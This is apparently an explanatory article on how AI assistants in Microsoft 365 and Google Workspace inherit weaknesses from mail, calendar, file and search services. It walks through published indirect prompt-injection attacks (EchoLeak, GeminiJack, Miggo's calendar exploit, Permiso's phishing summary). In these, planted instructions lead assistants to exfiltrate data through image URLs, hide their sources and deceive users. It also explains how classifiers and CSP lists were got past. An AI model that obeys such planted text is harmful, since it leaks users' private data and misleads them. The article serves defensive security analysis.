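# How AI assistants inherit the vulnerabilities of the cloud productivity suites they are built on

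## How an assistant is connected to the suite, and what it means to inherit a flaw

A productivity suite is a set of cloud services for mail, calendar, files, documents and chat under one account. Two familiar examples now include an AI assistant: Microsoft 365 has Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Google Workspace has Gemini. These assistants take requests in ordinary language, search the user's mail and files, and use a language model to write an answer. They can also take some actions, such as drafting a message.

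To answer a request, the assistant relies heavily on services the suite already had, such as mail storage, file storage, search and the sign-in system. These are its underlying services. When one of them has a weakness, the assistant may give an attacker a new way to exploit it or make an attack more damaging. Such a weakness is an inherited vulnerability. Following a single request from the keyboard to the screen shows where these vulnerabilities can arise.

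### From the request to the answer

Suppose an employee opens Copilot in Outlook on a Friday and types "summarise this week's messages about the budget".

The employee has already signed in through Microsoft Entra, the suite's identity service. Copilot follows the organisation's sign-in rules for all of Microsoft 365, including multifactor authentication and Conditional Access, which can refuse a device that fails the company's security checks. According to Microsoft's guide to Copilot's architecture, Copilot runs inside the organisation's tenant (its own partition of the Microsoft cloud), but each request reaches only what the signed-in user may open. Anyone who takes over the employee's session can therefore use Copilot with the employee's access.

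Before Copilot sends a user's prompt to a language model, it looks for relevant material, a step Microsoft calls grounding. It does this through Microsoft Graph, the interface to the suite's data. Graph covers Outlook mail, Teams chats and meetings, files in SharePoint and OneDrive, and records of who works with whom. Microsoft now calls the whole layer that draws on this data Work IQ. The layer also includes a memory of the user's past activity, tools for taking actions, and connectors to other vendors' business systems. An organisation that adds connectors makes its assistant depend on more services.

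Copilot needs a search index to find the budget messages. Microsoft describes one with a lexical part, which matches words, and a semantic part, which represents each piece of text as a vector, a long list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A search for the budget can therefore find a message about "next quarter's spending" even if it doesn't contain the word "budget". The index covers the employee's mailbox and text-based files in SharePoint, and edits to an indexed document enter the index immediately. The search also leaves out everything the user has no permission to open, which Microsoft calls security trimming.

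As Microsoft describes it, security trimming depends on who is reading the text, regardless of who wrote it. An email from a stranger passes once it reaches an employee's inbox, because the employee is allowed to read it.

Copilot then adds the retrieved excerpts to the employee's request and sends the combined text, called the context, to a large language model. Microsoft uses models from suppliers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. When a question calls for public information, Copilot Chat can also send search queries to Bing, which Microsoft runs separately from Microsoft 365 and under different data-handling terms.

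This arrangement is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The system fetches relevant documents and places them in the model's context before the model answers. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo et al., 2024) describes the usual process. The system splits documents into chunks and computes a vector for each one. It then computes a vector for the user's prompt, finds the chunks whose vectors are closest to it, and adds those chunks to the prompt. This lets the model answer questions about a company's budget that it never saw in training, but the answer then depends on whatever text the search returns.

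The model's reply goes back to Copilot, which queries Graph and the index again for post-processing and then sends the text to Outlook, sometimes with a command for the app to carry out. The suite also saves a copy of the exchange in the employee's mailbox, which the assistant uses as a source. The copy sits in a hidden folder that compliance staff can search.

The last step is to display the reply. If the employee works in a browser, the browser turns it into a page with formatting, links and sometimes images. Images matter for security because the browser requests each one from its address without the employee clicking anything. To limit this, the Copilot page has a Content Security Policy (CSP), a list of domains from which the browser may load images and other content. The list published in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia,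 2025) included domains belonging to SharePoint, Teams and Bing. The safety of an email summary therefore depends in part on how servers such as Bing's handle the requests they receive.

### When the context contains instructions

The model receives everything in its context as one run of text, including the employee's request and sentences from people the employee may never have met. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in content that the assistant reads, and the assistant follows them as if the user had given them. Microsoft (2025) lists web pages, emails, shared documents and the output of tools as possible carriers. White text on a white background or non-printing characters can hide the instructions from a human reader, but the technique requires no special format and also works in a plain text file.

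SQL injection is a similar problem in older software, but it has a known fix. An attacker types database commands into, say, the name field of a web form, and a carelessly written program runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which specify in advance which part is the command and which part is data, so that the database never executes the data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, from December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models allow no such fix, because a model only predicts the next token (a fragment of text) from the tokens so far, and nothing inside it separates instructions from data. Training and filters try to impose that distinction and can make a model less likely to follow a stray command, but David C concludes that complete prevention may never be possible.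 Microsoft likewise advises developers to assume that indirect prompt injection is inevitable and to design systems that limit its effects.

Text goes into the context to influence the answer, so not every injection does damage. Microsoft counts an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as data theft or an action the user did not intend.

RoyChowdhury and colleagues showed that an attacker can manipulate Copilot's answers by sharing a single file with the victim, without permission on any of the victim's other files. In their fictional company, Eve, a saleswoman, wants Bob, a sales director, to believe that jacket sales in one region have collapsed. When her forged sales report contained only false figures, Copilot presented them next to the genuine ones and linked to both documents, which would presumably have made Bob suspicious. The attack worked when the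 forged report also claimed priority over other documents, because Copilot then left the genuine report out. A further instruction stopped Copilot from citing its sources.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers have long called a program in Copilot's position a confused deputy, meaning a program with legitimate access that someone without that access tricks into using it on their behalf. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the original case, at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, which translates source code into machine code, had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. It would also write debugging output to any file a user named. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing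 records were lost.

Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's, and could not specify which applied to a given write. Hardy favoured using capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. If the user must supply the token for the debugging file, the compiler can write debugging output only to a file the user could already write to.

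Copilot differs slightly from the compiler in that it acts with one authority, the employee's, but takes instructions from both the employee and whoever wrote the retrieved text. Security trimming therefore does not stop an injected instruction from using the employee's access. If the instruction calls for the salary file and the employee is allowed to open it, the permission check correctly allows access and the theft goes ahead. Microsoft presents the same fact more favourably, noting that a successful attacker can reach only what the user can. This is a real limit, but an attacker who exploits a finance director's Copilot can still reach a great deal.

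David C thinks that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy but that a language model is "inherently confusable", so the sensible course is to restrict what the model can do. Ravia compares the model to a privileged program that an unprivileged one uses, and is more hopeful about detection. Ravia wants a new term, "LLM scope violation", for untrusted text that makes a model draw on trusted data elsewhere in its context, arguing that narrow categories lead to specific defences, as happened with certain memory bugs. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) disagrees and sees these attacks as examples of a familiar problem, that models cannot take the source of a piece of text into account once it is in the context.

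### Which flaws count as inherited

An inherited vulnerability starts in an underlying service and becomes exploitable, or more harmful, through the assistant. Prompt injection by itself is not inherited, because it is a weakness of the language model that the assistant would have in any suite. One way to identify inherited vulnerabilities is to ask what an attacker could still do if the assistant were switched off.

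Some flaws in a suite do just as much harm without the assistant. If a bug in the file store let outsiders open private documents by guessing their addresses (an invented example), those documents would be exposed whether or not anybody used Copilot, and switching it off would not help. The assistant shares the problem with every other program in the suite, but under a strict reading of the definition it has not inherited a flaw.

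Other flaws already do some harm without the assistant, which makes it worse. The usual example is oversharing, where files have looser permissions than their owners realise. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) cites a November 2024 report that Copilot customers had discovered the assistant could let them read HR documents and the chief executive's emails. If security trimming worked as Microsoft describes, those employees could already have opened the same material, had they known where to look. Switching Copilot off would make the files harder to find but would not correct their permissions.

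Other flaws were of no use to an attacker until the assistant made them reachable. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes one in Bing's image search, which would fetch a picture from any address it received. An attacker could use this to steal email by making Copilot include such an address, with the stolen text inside it, in an answer. Removing Copilot would close that route but leave the bug in place for the next product that can reach it.

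SearchLeak also shows why a whole attack rarely fits under one label. It needed one weakness in Bing, an older service, and two in Copilot's own handling of links and output. The word "unexploitable" is also uncertain, because it means only that nobody had found a way to exploit the flaw. A later discovery could show that it was dangerous all along.

### Three conditions for data theft

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three conditions for an injection to end in stolen data: the system around the model has access to private data, it takes in untrusted content, and it can communicate with the outside world in a way that could carry the data off. When all three hold, an attacker can plant an instruction, have the model collect the data, and receive it. The theft fails if any condition is missing, but other kinds of harm may still be possible. For example, Eve's forged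 sales report would mislead Bob without sending any data out.

A productivity suite meets all three conditions in normal use. The product is designed to access private data, and Microsoft lists the user's emails, files, chats and meetings among the sources for Copilot's answers. Untrusted content arrives because a mailbox accepts messages from almost anyone who knows the address. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) assumes an outside attacker who cannot log in or query Copilot and only sends ordinary text to an employee who occasionally asks Copilot for a summary. The private data and the untrusted content may even be in the same inbox, such as a password-reset message and the attacker's email.

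The way out is less obvious, because Copilot will not email a confidential file to a stranger on its own. Microsoft (2025) describes several channels that researchers have demonstrated against language-model systems or that tools make possible:

- An image address can contain the stolen data, which then leaks as soon as the browser loads the image.
- A link can carry data in the same way, but the user has to click it.
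- A tool that writes to a public place, such as an open code repository, can publish the data directly.
- If the attacker can observe whether a tool ran, each call or absence of a call conveys one bit of information.

A good answer normally includes links and images, and a suite exists largely to let people send things to each other. Closing these channels therefore means removing features, or at least adding checks to them.

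Vendors have nonetheless concentrated on blocking the routes by which data can leave. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated this kind of theft from April 2023 onwards, and notes that the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route out. Microsoft applies the same principle in Outlook, where Copilot may draft an email but the user must send it. This preference is understandable, because an assistant with no access to private data would have little to offer, and one that ignored incoming mail could not summarise this week's messages about the budget. But the vendor must then find every route out, including those through its own trusted domains, like the one used in EchoLeak. Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid having all three conditions together, but a company that buys an assistant for its mail and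 files can hardly do so.

### Gemini in Google Workspace

Google's assistant works similarly. Google's *Workspace Intelligence* describes the layer between the Gemini model and the customer's data. This layer interprets the request, plans a search across mail, documents, chats, calendar events, connected third-party sources and the web, and searches again if the first round finds too little. It then scores and compresses the results to fit the model's context. Retrieval again uses vectors, so a search for "Q3 revenue projections" can find a document called "Fall Financial Estimates". As with Copilot, Gemini cannot use a file that the user could not find by searching. In April 2026 Help Net Security's *Google’s Workspace Intelligence promises privacy while running on your data* (2026) quoted a Google vice president's assurance that the new layer runs on the same infrastructure as the rest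 of Workspace. Google presented this as a security advantage, and it may well be one, but sharing infrastructure is also how an assistant comes to inherit a suite's flaws.

Gemini and Copilot differ in some details. Gemini runs on Google's own models. For web searches, Google says it remains a data processor, acting on the customer's instructions, whereas Microsoft acts as an independent controller of the queries sent to Bing. Workspace administrators can stop Gemini from searching Gmail, Drive, Calendar or Chat, one service at a time, but users can still ask about a file they have open or link to. Microsoft 365 administrators can't turn off semantic indexing as a whole, but they can exclude particular SharePoint sites and restrict Copilot's use of files with sensitivity labels.

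The difference most relevant to Willison's conditions concerns files that outsiders can open or that came from outside the organisation. While a user works in such a file, Google by default stops Gemini from drawing on the organisation's Drive and Gmail. This keeps private data apart from untrusted content in one place where they would otherwise mix. Google describes the rule as a guard against accidental exposure, and users can override it. The rule applies only to files; for a stranger's email in Gmail, Google relies on checks that look for malicious content and exclude what they recognise.

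## Mail, invitations and shared files as a way in

Mail, calendars and file sharing accept material from outsiders because customers, suppliers and job applicants need to reach an organisation. Security teams have long worked to protect the people who open this material, and many of their filters look for links to fake sign-in pages and attachments that install malware. A message with no link or attachment can do little to a human reader except mislead them, but an assistant that reads it may carry out an instruction in it, using the recipient's access.

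### Calendar spam and the assistant

Google Calendar can add an invitation to someone's calendar before that person has answered it, so that they can see the proposed time and decide whether it suits them (Fortune, 2019). Spammers have used this feature too. Krebs on Security (2019) described unwanted events with dubious links appearing in Apple, Google and Microsoft calendars, and noted that a spammer needed only the email address tied to the calendar. In *No, You Aren’t Being Invited to Win a New Car*, the security company Tenable called this "a function of your calendar working as intended" rather than a vulnerability.

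That was a reasonable view while only people read calendars. A spam event was annoying but did real damage only if somebody clicked the link. But when Gemini answers questions about the user's schedule, the text of each event it looks up goes into the model's context. A stranger who knows the user's email address can therefore place text in front of a model that also has access to the user's mail and files, even though the calendar itself hasn't changed. If the organisation switched Gemini off, the spam and phishing links would remain, but the planted instructions would have no effect.

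Google's *Prevent spam by adding invitations from known senders only to your calendar* (2022) introduced an option that keeps a stranger's event off the calendar until the user accepts it. Known senders are people in the same company domain, people in the user's contacts, and anyone the user has interacted with before. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, doubt that this stops a determined attacker, who may well be a colleague, a former friend or a spouse. They also note Google's warning that the setting may reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts, which could discourage people from using it. Even with the setting on, a stranger's invitation still arrives as an email, and Gemini reads email as well.

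Some organisations have tightened the setting anyway. Grossi (2026), in *Google Calendaring with Outside Collaborators*, announced that Brown University was moving its default from "From everyone" to known senders because calendar phishing had increased. Some fake events had reached calendars without an accompanying email or had bypassed the university's mail filters.

In August 2026 Google began letting administrators remove users' options for adding invitations to their calendars, according to TheNote's *New admin controls for adding invitations to Google Calendar*. Previously, administrators could set only a default, which users could override. The new control is initially set to "From everyone". But Calendly's *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders*, updated in September 2026, says that by default Google adds events automatically only when the user has dealt with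 the sender before. The first may be describing the limit an administrator imposes and the second the choice a user starts with, so an administrator would do better to check the setting than to assume it.

### How a planted message reaches the model

An attacker's message has no effect until a request brings it into the assistant's context, and the assistant reads only a small part of the user's data for any one request. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which analyses these attacks as a kind of malware, describes the example of a planted calendar event. The event can take effect whenever the user asks about the calendar, but it isn't guaranteed to.

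An attacker's chance of getting text in front of the assistant depends on how the assistant selects its material. If the user asks what is on the calendar this week, the assistant needs all of that week's events, whatever their wording, so an attacker's invitation dated that week has a good chance of being included. Similarly, if the user asks for the latest emails, the assistant is more likely to read one the attacker has just sent.

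A question such as "what did we agree with the caterers?" is harder for an attacker to exploit, because the assistant has to search by meaning and fetches only the chunks of text closest to the question. It might fetch a planted message about catering, but probably not one about tax, however cleverly the message's instructions are written.

Attackers can improve these odds without knowing what the user will ask. They can write about something that employees look up often, such as holidays or expenses, or send several items on different subjects. They can also write one long message that covers many subjects, so that each chunk can match a different question, as in the researchers' EchoLeak email. Defenders can look for such messages, because few genuine messages from outside answer questions about holidays, expenses and a product launch at once.

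The assistant may also read items that the user is unlikely to see. Daily Security Review's *Google Calendar Invites Let Researchers Hijack Gemini in Stealthy Prompt-Injection Attack* reports that the Calendar interface displayed only five events and hid the rest under "Show more", but Gemini read them all. An attacker who sent several invitations could keep the malicious one out of view.

Two features make retrieval matter less. If a user opens an email and presses a "Summarise" button, the assistant doesn't have to search for the message. Gemini also has a long-term memory, Saved Info, which it uses in later conversations. If an injected instruction gets something stored there, the attacker's text can influence those conversations without Gemini fetching the original message again. Nassi and colleagues cite an earlier demonstration of this by the security researcher Johann Rehberger.

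### Attacks on Google's assistants

In early 2025, Nassi and colleagues tested attacks on the Gemini web app, the Gemini mobile app and Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. In most of their demonstrations, they put an instruction in the title of a calendar invitation, and the user then asked Gemini an everyday question about upcoming events.

Gemini's design included a barrier against part of this. A central model, the orchestrator, plans the work, and only it can start the specialised agents for Calendar, Gmail, smart-home devices and other services. Each agent keeps its own context private and passes back only its output. But the Calendar agent's output is a list of the user's events, so the planted title reached the orchestrator along with the genuine ones. The attacker often used the title to instruct Gemini to wait until the user typed something common, such as a word of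 thanks. When the user did so, the orchestrator processed the new message with the attacker's instruction already in its context, and it could call a different agent.

The researchers used this route to make Gemini delete an appointment, promote an investment, switch on a boiler, open the windows of a flat and join a Zoom call that streamed video of the user. They stole data with two invitations. One led Gemini to write a web address containing the titles of the user's meetings, and the other led it to open that address in the phone's browser, which sent six titles to an outside server. An email attack leaked the subject line of another message in the same way. The attacks that opened other apps worked only on Android.

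The study lists fourteen scenarios, though some go beyond what the researchers demonstrated themselves. For disinformation they rely on Rehberger's work, and they describe a self-spreading worm as something an attacker could build from the email theft. They rate ten of the fourteen as a high to critical risk. (The paper gives this share as 73%, although ten out of fourteen is 71%.)

That percentage comes from risk ratings, though news reports could easily mistake it for a success rate. Each rating combines the possible harm with a likelihood score, which averages six factors: the equipment, expertise, knowledge and preparation time the attack takes, how often the opportunity arises, and what the user has to do. None of these factors measures how often Gemini follows an attacker's instructions. The likelihood score is high because an attacker needs only a laptop, a computing graduate's skills,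 the target's email address and less than a day.

The researchers reported their findings to Google in February 2025. In a statement that June, Google described the techniques as "theoretical", a curious word for attacks that the researchers had filmed, but it also set out substantial changes:

- Gemini now asks the user to confirm sensitive operations, including risky ones that involve Workspace data, other apps or devices.
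- Google improved the detection of suspicious web addresses, which Gemini removes from its output.
- A classifier filters out malicious instructions in the content Gemini reads.

Google then reran the researchers' original attacks, with many variations, and reported that the defences held.

A second attack, GeminiJack, which Noma Security found in June 2025, went after more data. It targeted Gemini Enterprise, a set of AI tools that can search a company's Workspace data. According to SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*, the attacker could plant an instruction in an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document. When an employee made an ordinary search on a related subject, the system retrieved the planted item. Gemini then ran the attacker's search as well as the employee's, for instance for all emails from the sales department. It put the results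 into the address of an image, and the employee's browser sent them to the attacker when it tried to load the image.

GeminiJack could therefore reach whatever the employee could search in Gmail, Calendar, Docs and other connected sources, whereas the attack by Nassi and colleagues had taken a handful of titles. Noma demonstrated the theft on video and called the attack zero-click because the employee never had to open the planted item. Nassi and colleagues call their own attack, which also relied on a routine request, "1/2-click". Both labels are reasonable, because the user does have to make a request, but it looks harmless and is of a kind many users make every day.

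Google took until November 2025 to resolve the problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* reports that Google changed how Gemini Enterprise and a related product, Vertex AI Search, work with their retrieval and indexing systems, and separated the two products completely. Noma says the fix addresses the confusion between instructions and content. Its research lead, Sasi Levi, told SC Media that Google had not disclosed the technical details, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well the fix would work against a different attack.

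In January 2026 another company, Miggo Security, disclosed an attack that used the calendar both to give Gemini an instruction and to extract the user's data. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attacker hid the instruction in the description of an invitation. When the user asked Gemini a question such as whether they had any meetings on Tuesday, Gemini summarised the user's private meetings for a day, wrote the summary in the description of a new event, and then gave the user a harmless answer.

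In many companies' calendar configurations, the attacker could see the new event and read the summary in it. This presumably favours attackers who can already see the victim's calendar, such as colleagues. Calendar sharing normally follows the user's choices about which meetings are private, but Gemini copied the details of private meetings into an event without the same protection.

Google has fixed this flaw too. Miggo published it about seven months after Google announced confirmations for sensitive operations, yet the user in Miggo's attack confirmed nothing. If the confirmations were already active when Miggo ran its test, creating a calendar event did not trigger one. A designer might leave that action out because users often ask Gemini to create events, and confirming every one would be tiresome.

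### A phishing message inside Copilot's summary

An attacker can also do harm without taking any data, by using the assistant to deliver a message that the user will believe. In January 2026, the security company Permiso reported a flaw of this kind, CVE-2026-26133, in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft confirmed it within days and finished distributing the fixes on 11 March.

Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* describes an attack that starts with a routine-looking email containing instructions for Copilot at the end. Formatting can hide these instructions from the recipient but not from Copilot. When the recipient asks for a summary, Copilot produces a normal one and then adds the attacker's fake security alert, for example about a sign-in from an unknown device, with a link to click.

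Email formatting has long let senders hide text, but on its own this was of little use to phishers because recipients couldn't see the hidden warning. Copilot makes that text visible in its summary panel, where it is more convincing. Companies train employees to distrust alarming emails, but a warning in the panel appears to come from Microsoft, or at least from a tool their employer has approved.

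Permiso tried the attack in three places where a user can summarise email: the "Summarize" button in Outlook, the Copilot chat pane beside the message, and Copilot in Teams. The Outlook button sometimes refused and sometimes gave a normal summary, occasionally with traces of the planted text. The chat pane was usually more cautious, but it also complied in some email clients. Copilot in Teams was the most likely to include the attacker's addition. Permiso doesn't say how many trials it ran, so these comparisons are rough, but they show that an administrator who tests one Copilot interface learns little about the others. Employees are unlikely to know that the interfaces differ.

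In some tests the attack went further than a false warning. Copilot followed the hidden instructions to search for recent Teams messages and put what it found into the attacker's link. Clicking the link could send that text to the attacker's server. Permiso says theft is not guaranteed, since it depends on the user's permissions, how the app displays links and the organisation's other security controls.

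Microsoft classified the flaw by this second danger, as an information disclosure vulnerability, in the record it supplied to GCVE's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026). It rated the severity 7.1 out of 10 and noted that the attack requires action by the user. It rated the impact on confidentiality high and the impact on integrity, which would cover a falsified summary, low. That ranking may understate the harm to an employee who types a password into a fake sign-in page because Copilot seemed to recommend it. In March 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation.

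The record lists twenty affected apps, almost all of them for phones and tablets, including versions of Word, Excel and the Edge browser. One flaw in how Copilot handled email required updates to many programs that have little to do with email. The likely reason, based on Permiso's timeline, is that Microsoft traced part of the problem to how certain apps displayed Copilot's output and handled links, and had to correct that in each app.

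### Why screening incoming text is hard

Microsoft calls this threat a cross-prompt injection attack (XPIA). To defend against it, both Microsoft and Google use classifiers to inspect content before the model acts on it. A classifier is a program, often a smaller language model, trained on examples of malicious and harmless text to estimate how likely new text is to contain an attack. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the assistant can leave the text out, warn the user or refuse the request.

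Screening does stop crude attempts. Permiso first tested a short email containing a blunt order to Copilot, which detected the suspicious content and refused to summarise the email. Permiso then surrounded the instruction with more ordinary business text. Outlook's summary button gave a normal summary without the planted message, but Copilot in Teams repeated the message at the end of its answer.

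Attacks are hard to spot partly because office mail is full of legitimate instructions. A manager may write "please summarise Tuesday's meetings and put the notes in the calendar", which is close to the instructions Miggo planted for Gemini. The wording alone doesn't show whether such a sentence is an attack, because that depends on who wrote it, whether it was meant for the person or the assistant, and whether the user wants it done. The EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier by addressing its instructions to the human recipient.

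Older security filters can often rely on a fixed feature of an attack, such as the fingerprint of a known malicious file. Instructions written in ordinary language have few such features, because an attacker can word the same instruction in countless ways. Nassi and colleagues therefore compare their attacks to polymorphic malware, which changes its form to avoid detection. They also suggest some simple rules, such as looking for the @ sign that users type to call one of Gemini's agents. This rule takes little effort to apply and there is little reason to object to it, but it catches only attacks that need the sign, and Miggo's instruction could be written in plain sentences.

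Companies receive so many harmless messages that even a classifier with a low error rate can block many legitimate ones. Suppose a company receives 50,000 outside emails a day and its classifier wrongly flags one harmless email in a thousand. The assistant would then ignore or refuse about 50 legitimate emails every day, perhaps including a customer's order, even though the company might receive no attacks on most days. The company could raise the threshold to reduce these errors, but the classifier would then miss more real attacks. Attackers can also open their own account, as Nassi and colleagues did for research, and try different wordings until one gets through.

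Schneier on Security's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (2025), a commentary on the Nassi study, is about as pessimistic as David C and argues that there is no remedy without new fundamental science. Nassi and colleagues are more hopeful about combining defences. They estimate that an attacker facing several at once would need expert knowledge of AI, a cluster of graphics processors and months of preparation, which would lower every risk in their study to medium or below. But they did not test this by attacking a system with all those defences. Google combined different defences, and Miggo later got past Gemini's protections with what SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* calls a simple payload.

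One defence that Nassi and colleagues propose has the assistant work out its response twice, once with the outside content and once without it, and ask the user to confirm if the two lead to different actions. This avoids having to judge the text itself. A question about Tuesday's meetings should not create a new event, so an attack like Miggo's would stand out. The method helps less when the user wants the assistant to act on a message's contents, such as by adding the date in a supplier's email to the calendar. The content then changes the action for a good reason, but the user gets a confirmation request much like the one an attack would produce.

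## Trusted domains that carry data out

A planted instruction can make an assistant gather private data, but the attacker still has to receive that data. In GeminiJack and several other attacks, the data left in an image's URL. Vendors try to prevent this by limiting which domains the assistant's page may load images from. In two attacks disclosed in 2025, on Microsoft and Salesforce products, researchers got the data out through domains on the vendor's approved list.

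### How loading an image can leak data

A browser automatically requests each picture on a page from its own address. An address begins with a domain, which determines the server, and can continue with almost any text. The server normally uses that text to select the picture, but most web servers also log the addresses they receive.

Suppose an image's address consists of the attacker's domain followed by "merger-signing-on-12-May". When the browser requests the image, the attacker's server logs those words. The image doesn't have to exist, and the user may see only a broken-image symbol.

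Marketing companies have long used a mild version of this trick, putting a tiny image in an email to learn whether the recipient opened it. They write the image's address before they send the email, so it can contain only what they already know. But an assistant writes its answer after reading the user's data, so an attacker who controls part of that answer can have the model put the data into the address.

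### What a Content Security Policy can check

The server sends a page's CSP with the page, and the browser enforces it. The policy can have separate lists of allowed domains for scripts, images and other content. If the attacker's domain is not on the image list, the browser never sends the image request, and the secret stays on the user's computer. According to W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), the current draft of the web standard, such lists can limit data theft, but developers should treat CSP as a backup for other protections.

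An entry on the list can be a single host or a wildcard that covers every subdomain of a domain. The browser also blocks a request if a listed server redirects it to an unlisted one. But the browser can't check what a listed server does with a request after receiving it, so the CSP doesn't apply if that server fetches another address itself.

CSP therefore works only if every listed domain is safe. In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (2016), Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues at Google examined 26,011 different policies from Google's search index. Of the 15 domains most often listed for scripts, 14 hosted something an attacker could use to bypass the policy. The researchers concluded that maintaining a secure list for a complex application is "infeasible in practice".

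Their figures concern scripts, because a malicious script can take over a page. They thought the lists for other content, including images, added little unless the policy already stopped malicious scripts. That was sensible for an ordinary website, but an attacker who can influence an assistant's answer may need only an image. Their remedy, a one-time code that marks each approved script, doesn't help much here either. The assistant's page creates images from whatever the model writes, so it would approve the attacker's image too.

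Copilot's page had an unusually varied list of trusted domains. The version Ravia published has 29 different entries, 11 of them wildcards. Fourteen appear twice, which suggests that somebody merged older lists. Besides SharePoint, Teams and Bing, the list includes LinkedIn's image server, several hosts for the icons of connected apps, and storage servers for Microsoft's Chinese and US government clouds. An assistant that draws on the whole suite has to display file previews, chat pictures and search results from services that different teams run on different domains, so removing a domain could leave gaps in its answers.

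The SharePoint wildcard was especially broad because each organisation that uses SharePoint gets its own subdomain. The entry therefore covered every other Microsoft customer's SharePoint site, including any that an attacker might set up.

### EchoLeak, from the email to the answer

Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. The researchers spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). They and Microsoft disclosed the flaw publicly on 11 June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711.

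The attack started with a long email that could come from any sender. To get Copilot to retrieve it, the researchers repeated its instructions under each of its many subjects. They had also considered a subtler method based on random character changes, such as replacing "a" with "@". A language model can still read the altered text, but the changes can greatly alter the vector that represents it.

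In a test with one of OpenAI's embedding models, which turn text into vectors, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The pair "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science" scored higher. An attacker might therefore spread altered copies across the search index so that many questions retrieve one. Ravia dropped the idea because Microsoft had not published which embedding model Copilot uses, and because the simpler method already worked for questions on various topics.

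The email got past Microsoft's classifier because it seemed to address the employee and never mentioned AI. Ravia attributes this partly to a shortage of realistic examples to train such classifiers on.

Once the email was in Copilot's context, its instructions led Copilot to put the most sensitive information there into a web address. That context could include the earlier conversation, the files and messages Copilot had fetched for the employee's question, and details such as the employee's name. The instructions also cited compliance as a pretext for never mentioning the email, so Copilot left it out of its references.

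Goldman describes Copilot as scanning email in the background, but Ravia says the employee still had to ask a question that retrieved the message. Aim Labs calls EchoLeak "zero-click" in the same sense that Noma used the term for GeminiJack.

Copilot also had a filter that removed links to outside websites from its answers. It writes those answers in Markdown, a plain-text notation that the page converts into formatted text. A Markdown link usually has its address right beside its text, but it can instead have a label there and the address elsewhere, like a footnote. The filter missed links in the footnote form, so the researchers could display a working link to their own server. An employee who clicked it would send them the data.

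Willison thinks Microsoft forgot the less familiar form of link. Checking the finished page would probably have prevented the mistake, because both forms become the same kind of link there.

The filter had the same gap for images. The researchers replaced the link with an image so that the browser would send the request as soon as it displayed the answer, but the CSP blocked the request because their server's domain was not on Copilot's list of allowed domains.

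### The SharePoint and Teams routes

The researchers now needed a server on Microsoft's list that would pass the data on. They tried SharePoint first. Customers can no longer run their own code on SharePoint's servers, so the researchers couldn't set up a site to forward the data. But they found a service that fetches material from an outside address so that a SharePoint site can embed it. The browser sent SharePoint an image request containing the researchers' address and the stolen data, and SharePoint's server then contacted that address.

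This completed the theft only if the employee had connected to SharePoint and accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Many employees would ignore an invitation to a site they had never heard of, and a company can train the others to do the same. SharePoint presumably required the invitation to keep uninvited visitors from seeing the site's contents, but here the requirement happened to protect the employee.

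The researchers then found a Teams service that also fetched outside addresses but required no invitation. Reddy and Gujral describe it as part of the system that produces previews. When the browser requested the image from Teams, Microsoft's server passed the data to the researchers. The employee had only asked Copilot a question. The CSP allowed both routes because it listed both domains, although the Teams route was much easier to exploit.

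Reddy and Gujral classify the Teams step as server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes a trusted server fetch an address of the attacker's choosing. This fits Ravia's account better than Willison's description of the Teams service as an open redirect, a page that sends the browser on to any address it is given. An open redirect would not explain the theft, because the browser would have checked the new address against the CSP and blocked it. Changing the browser's redirect checks would therefore not help. Microsoft would have to restrict what the Teams server fetches or stop Copilot's page from using the Teams service.

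The server-side fetch also makes the theft harder for the victim's organisation to notice. The employee's browser contacts only Teams, and Microsoft's server makes the connection to the attacker. A company that blocks or investigates traffic to unfamiliar domains would probably see nothing unusual.

Closing the Teams route would not make the other domains on the list safe. Bing was already on the list when Ravia published it, and in 2026 Varonis showed with SearchLeak that Bing could also carry data out.

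### Which of the weaknesses Copilot inherited

EchoLeak combined mistakes in Copilot with features that browsers and Microsoft's other services had for their own purposes.

| What the attack relied on | Layer | Older than Copilot? |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers can send an employee email | Mail service | Yes, by design |
| The classifier missed instructions that seemed to address a person | Copilot's input screening | No |
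| The model followed them and used private data | Language model | No |
| The filter missed footnote-style links and images | Copilot's output handling | No, though this form of Markdown is older |
| Images load without a click | Browser | Yes |
| The page accepted images from whole domains | Copilot's CSP | The list was Copilot's own, but many older sites take the same approach |
| A server fetched outside addresses on request | SharePoint and Teams | Probably |

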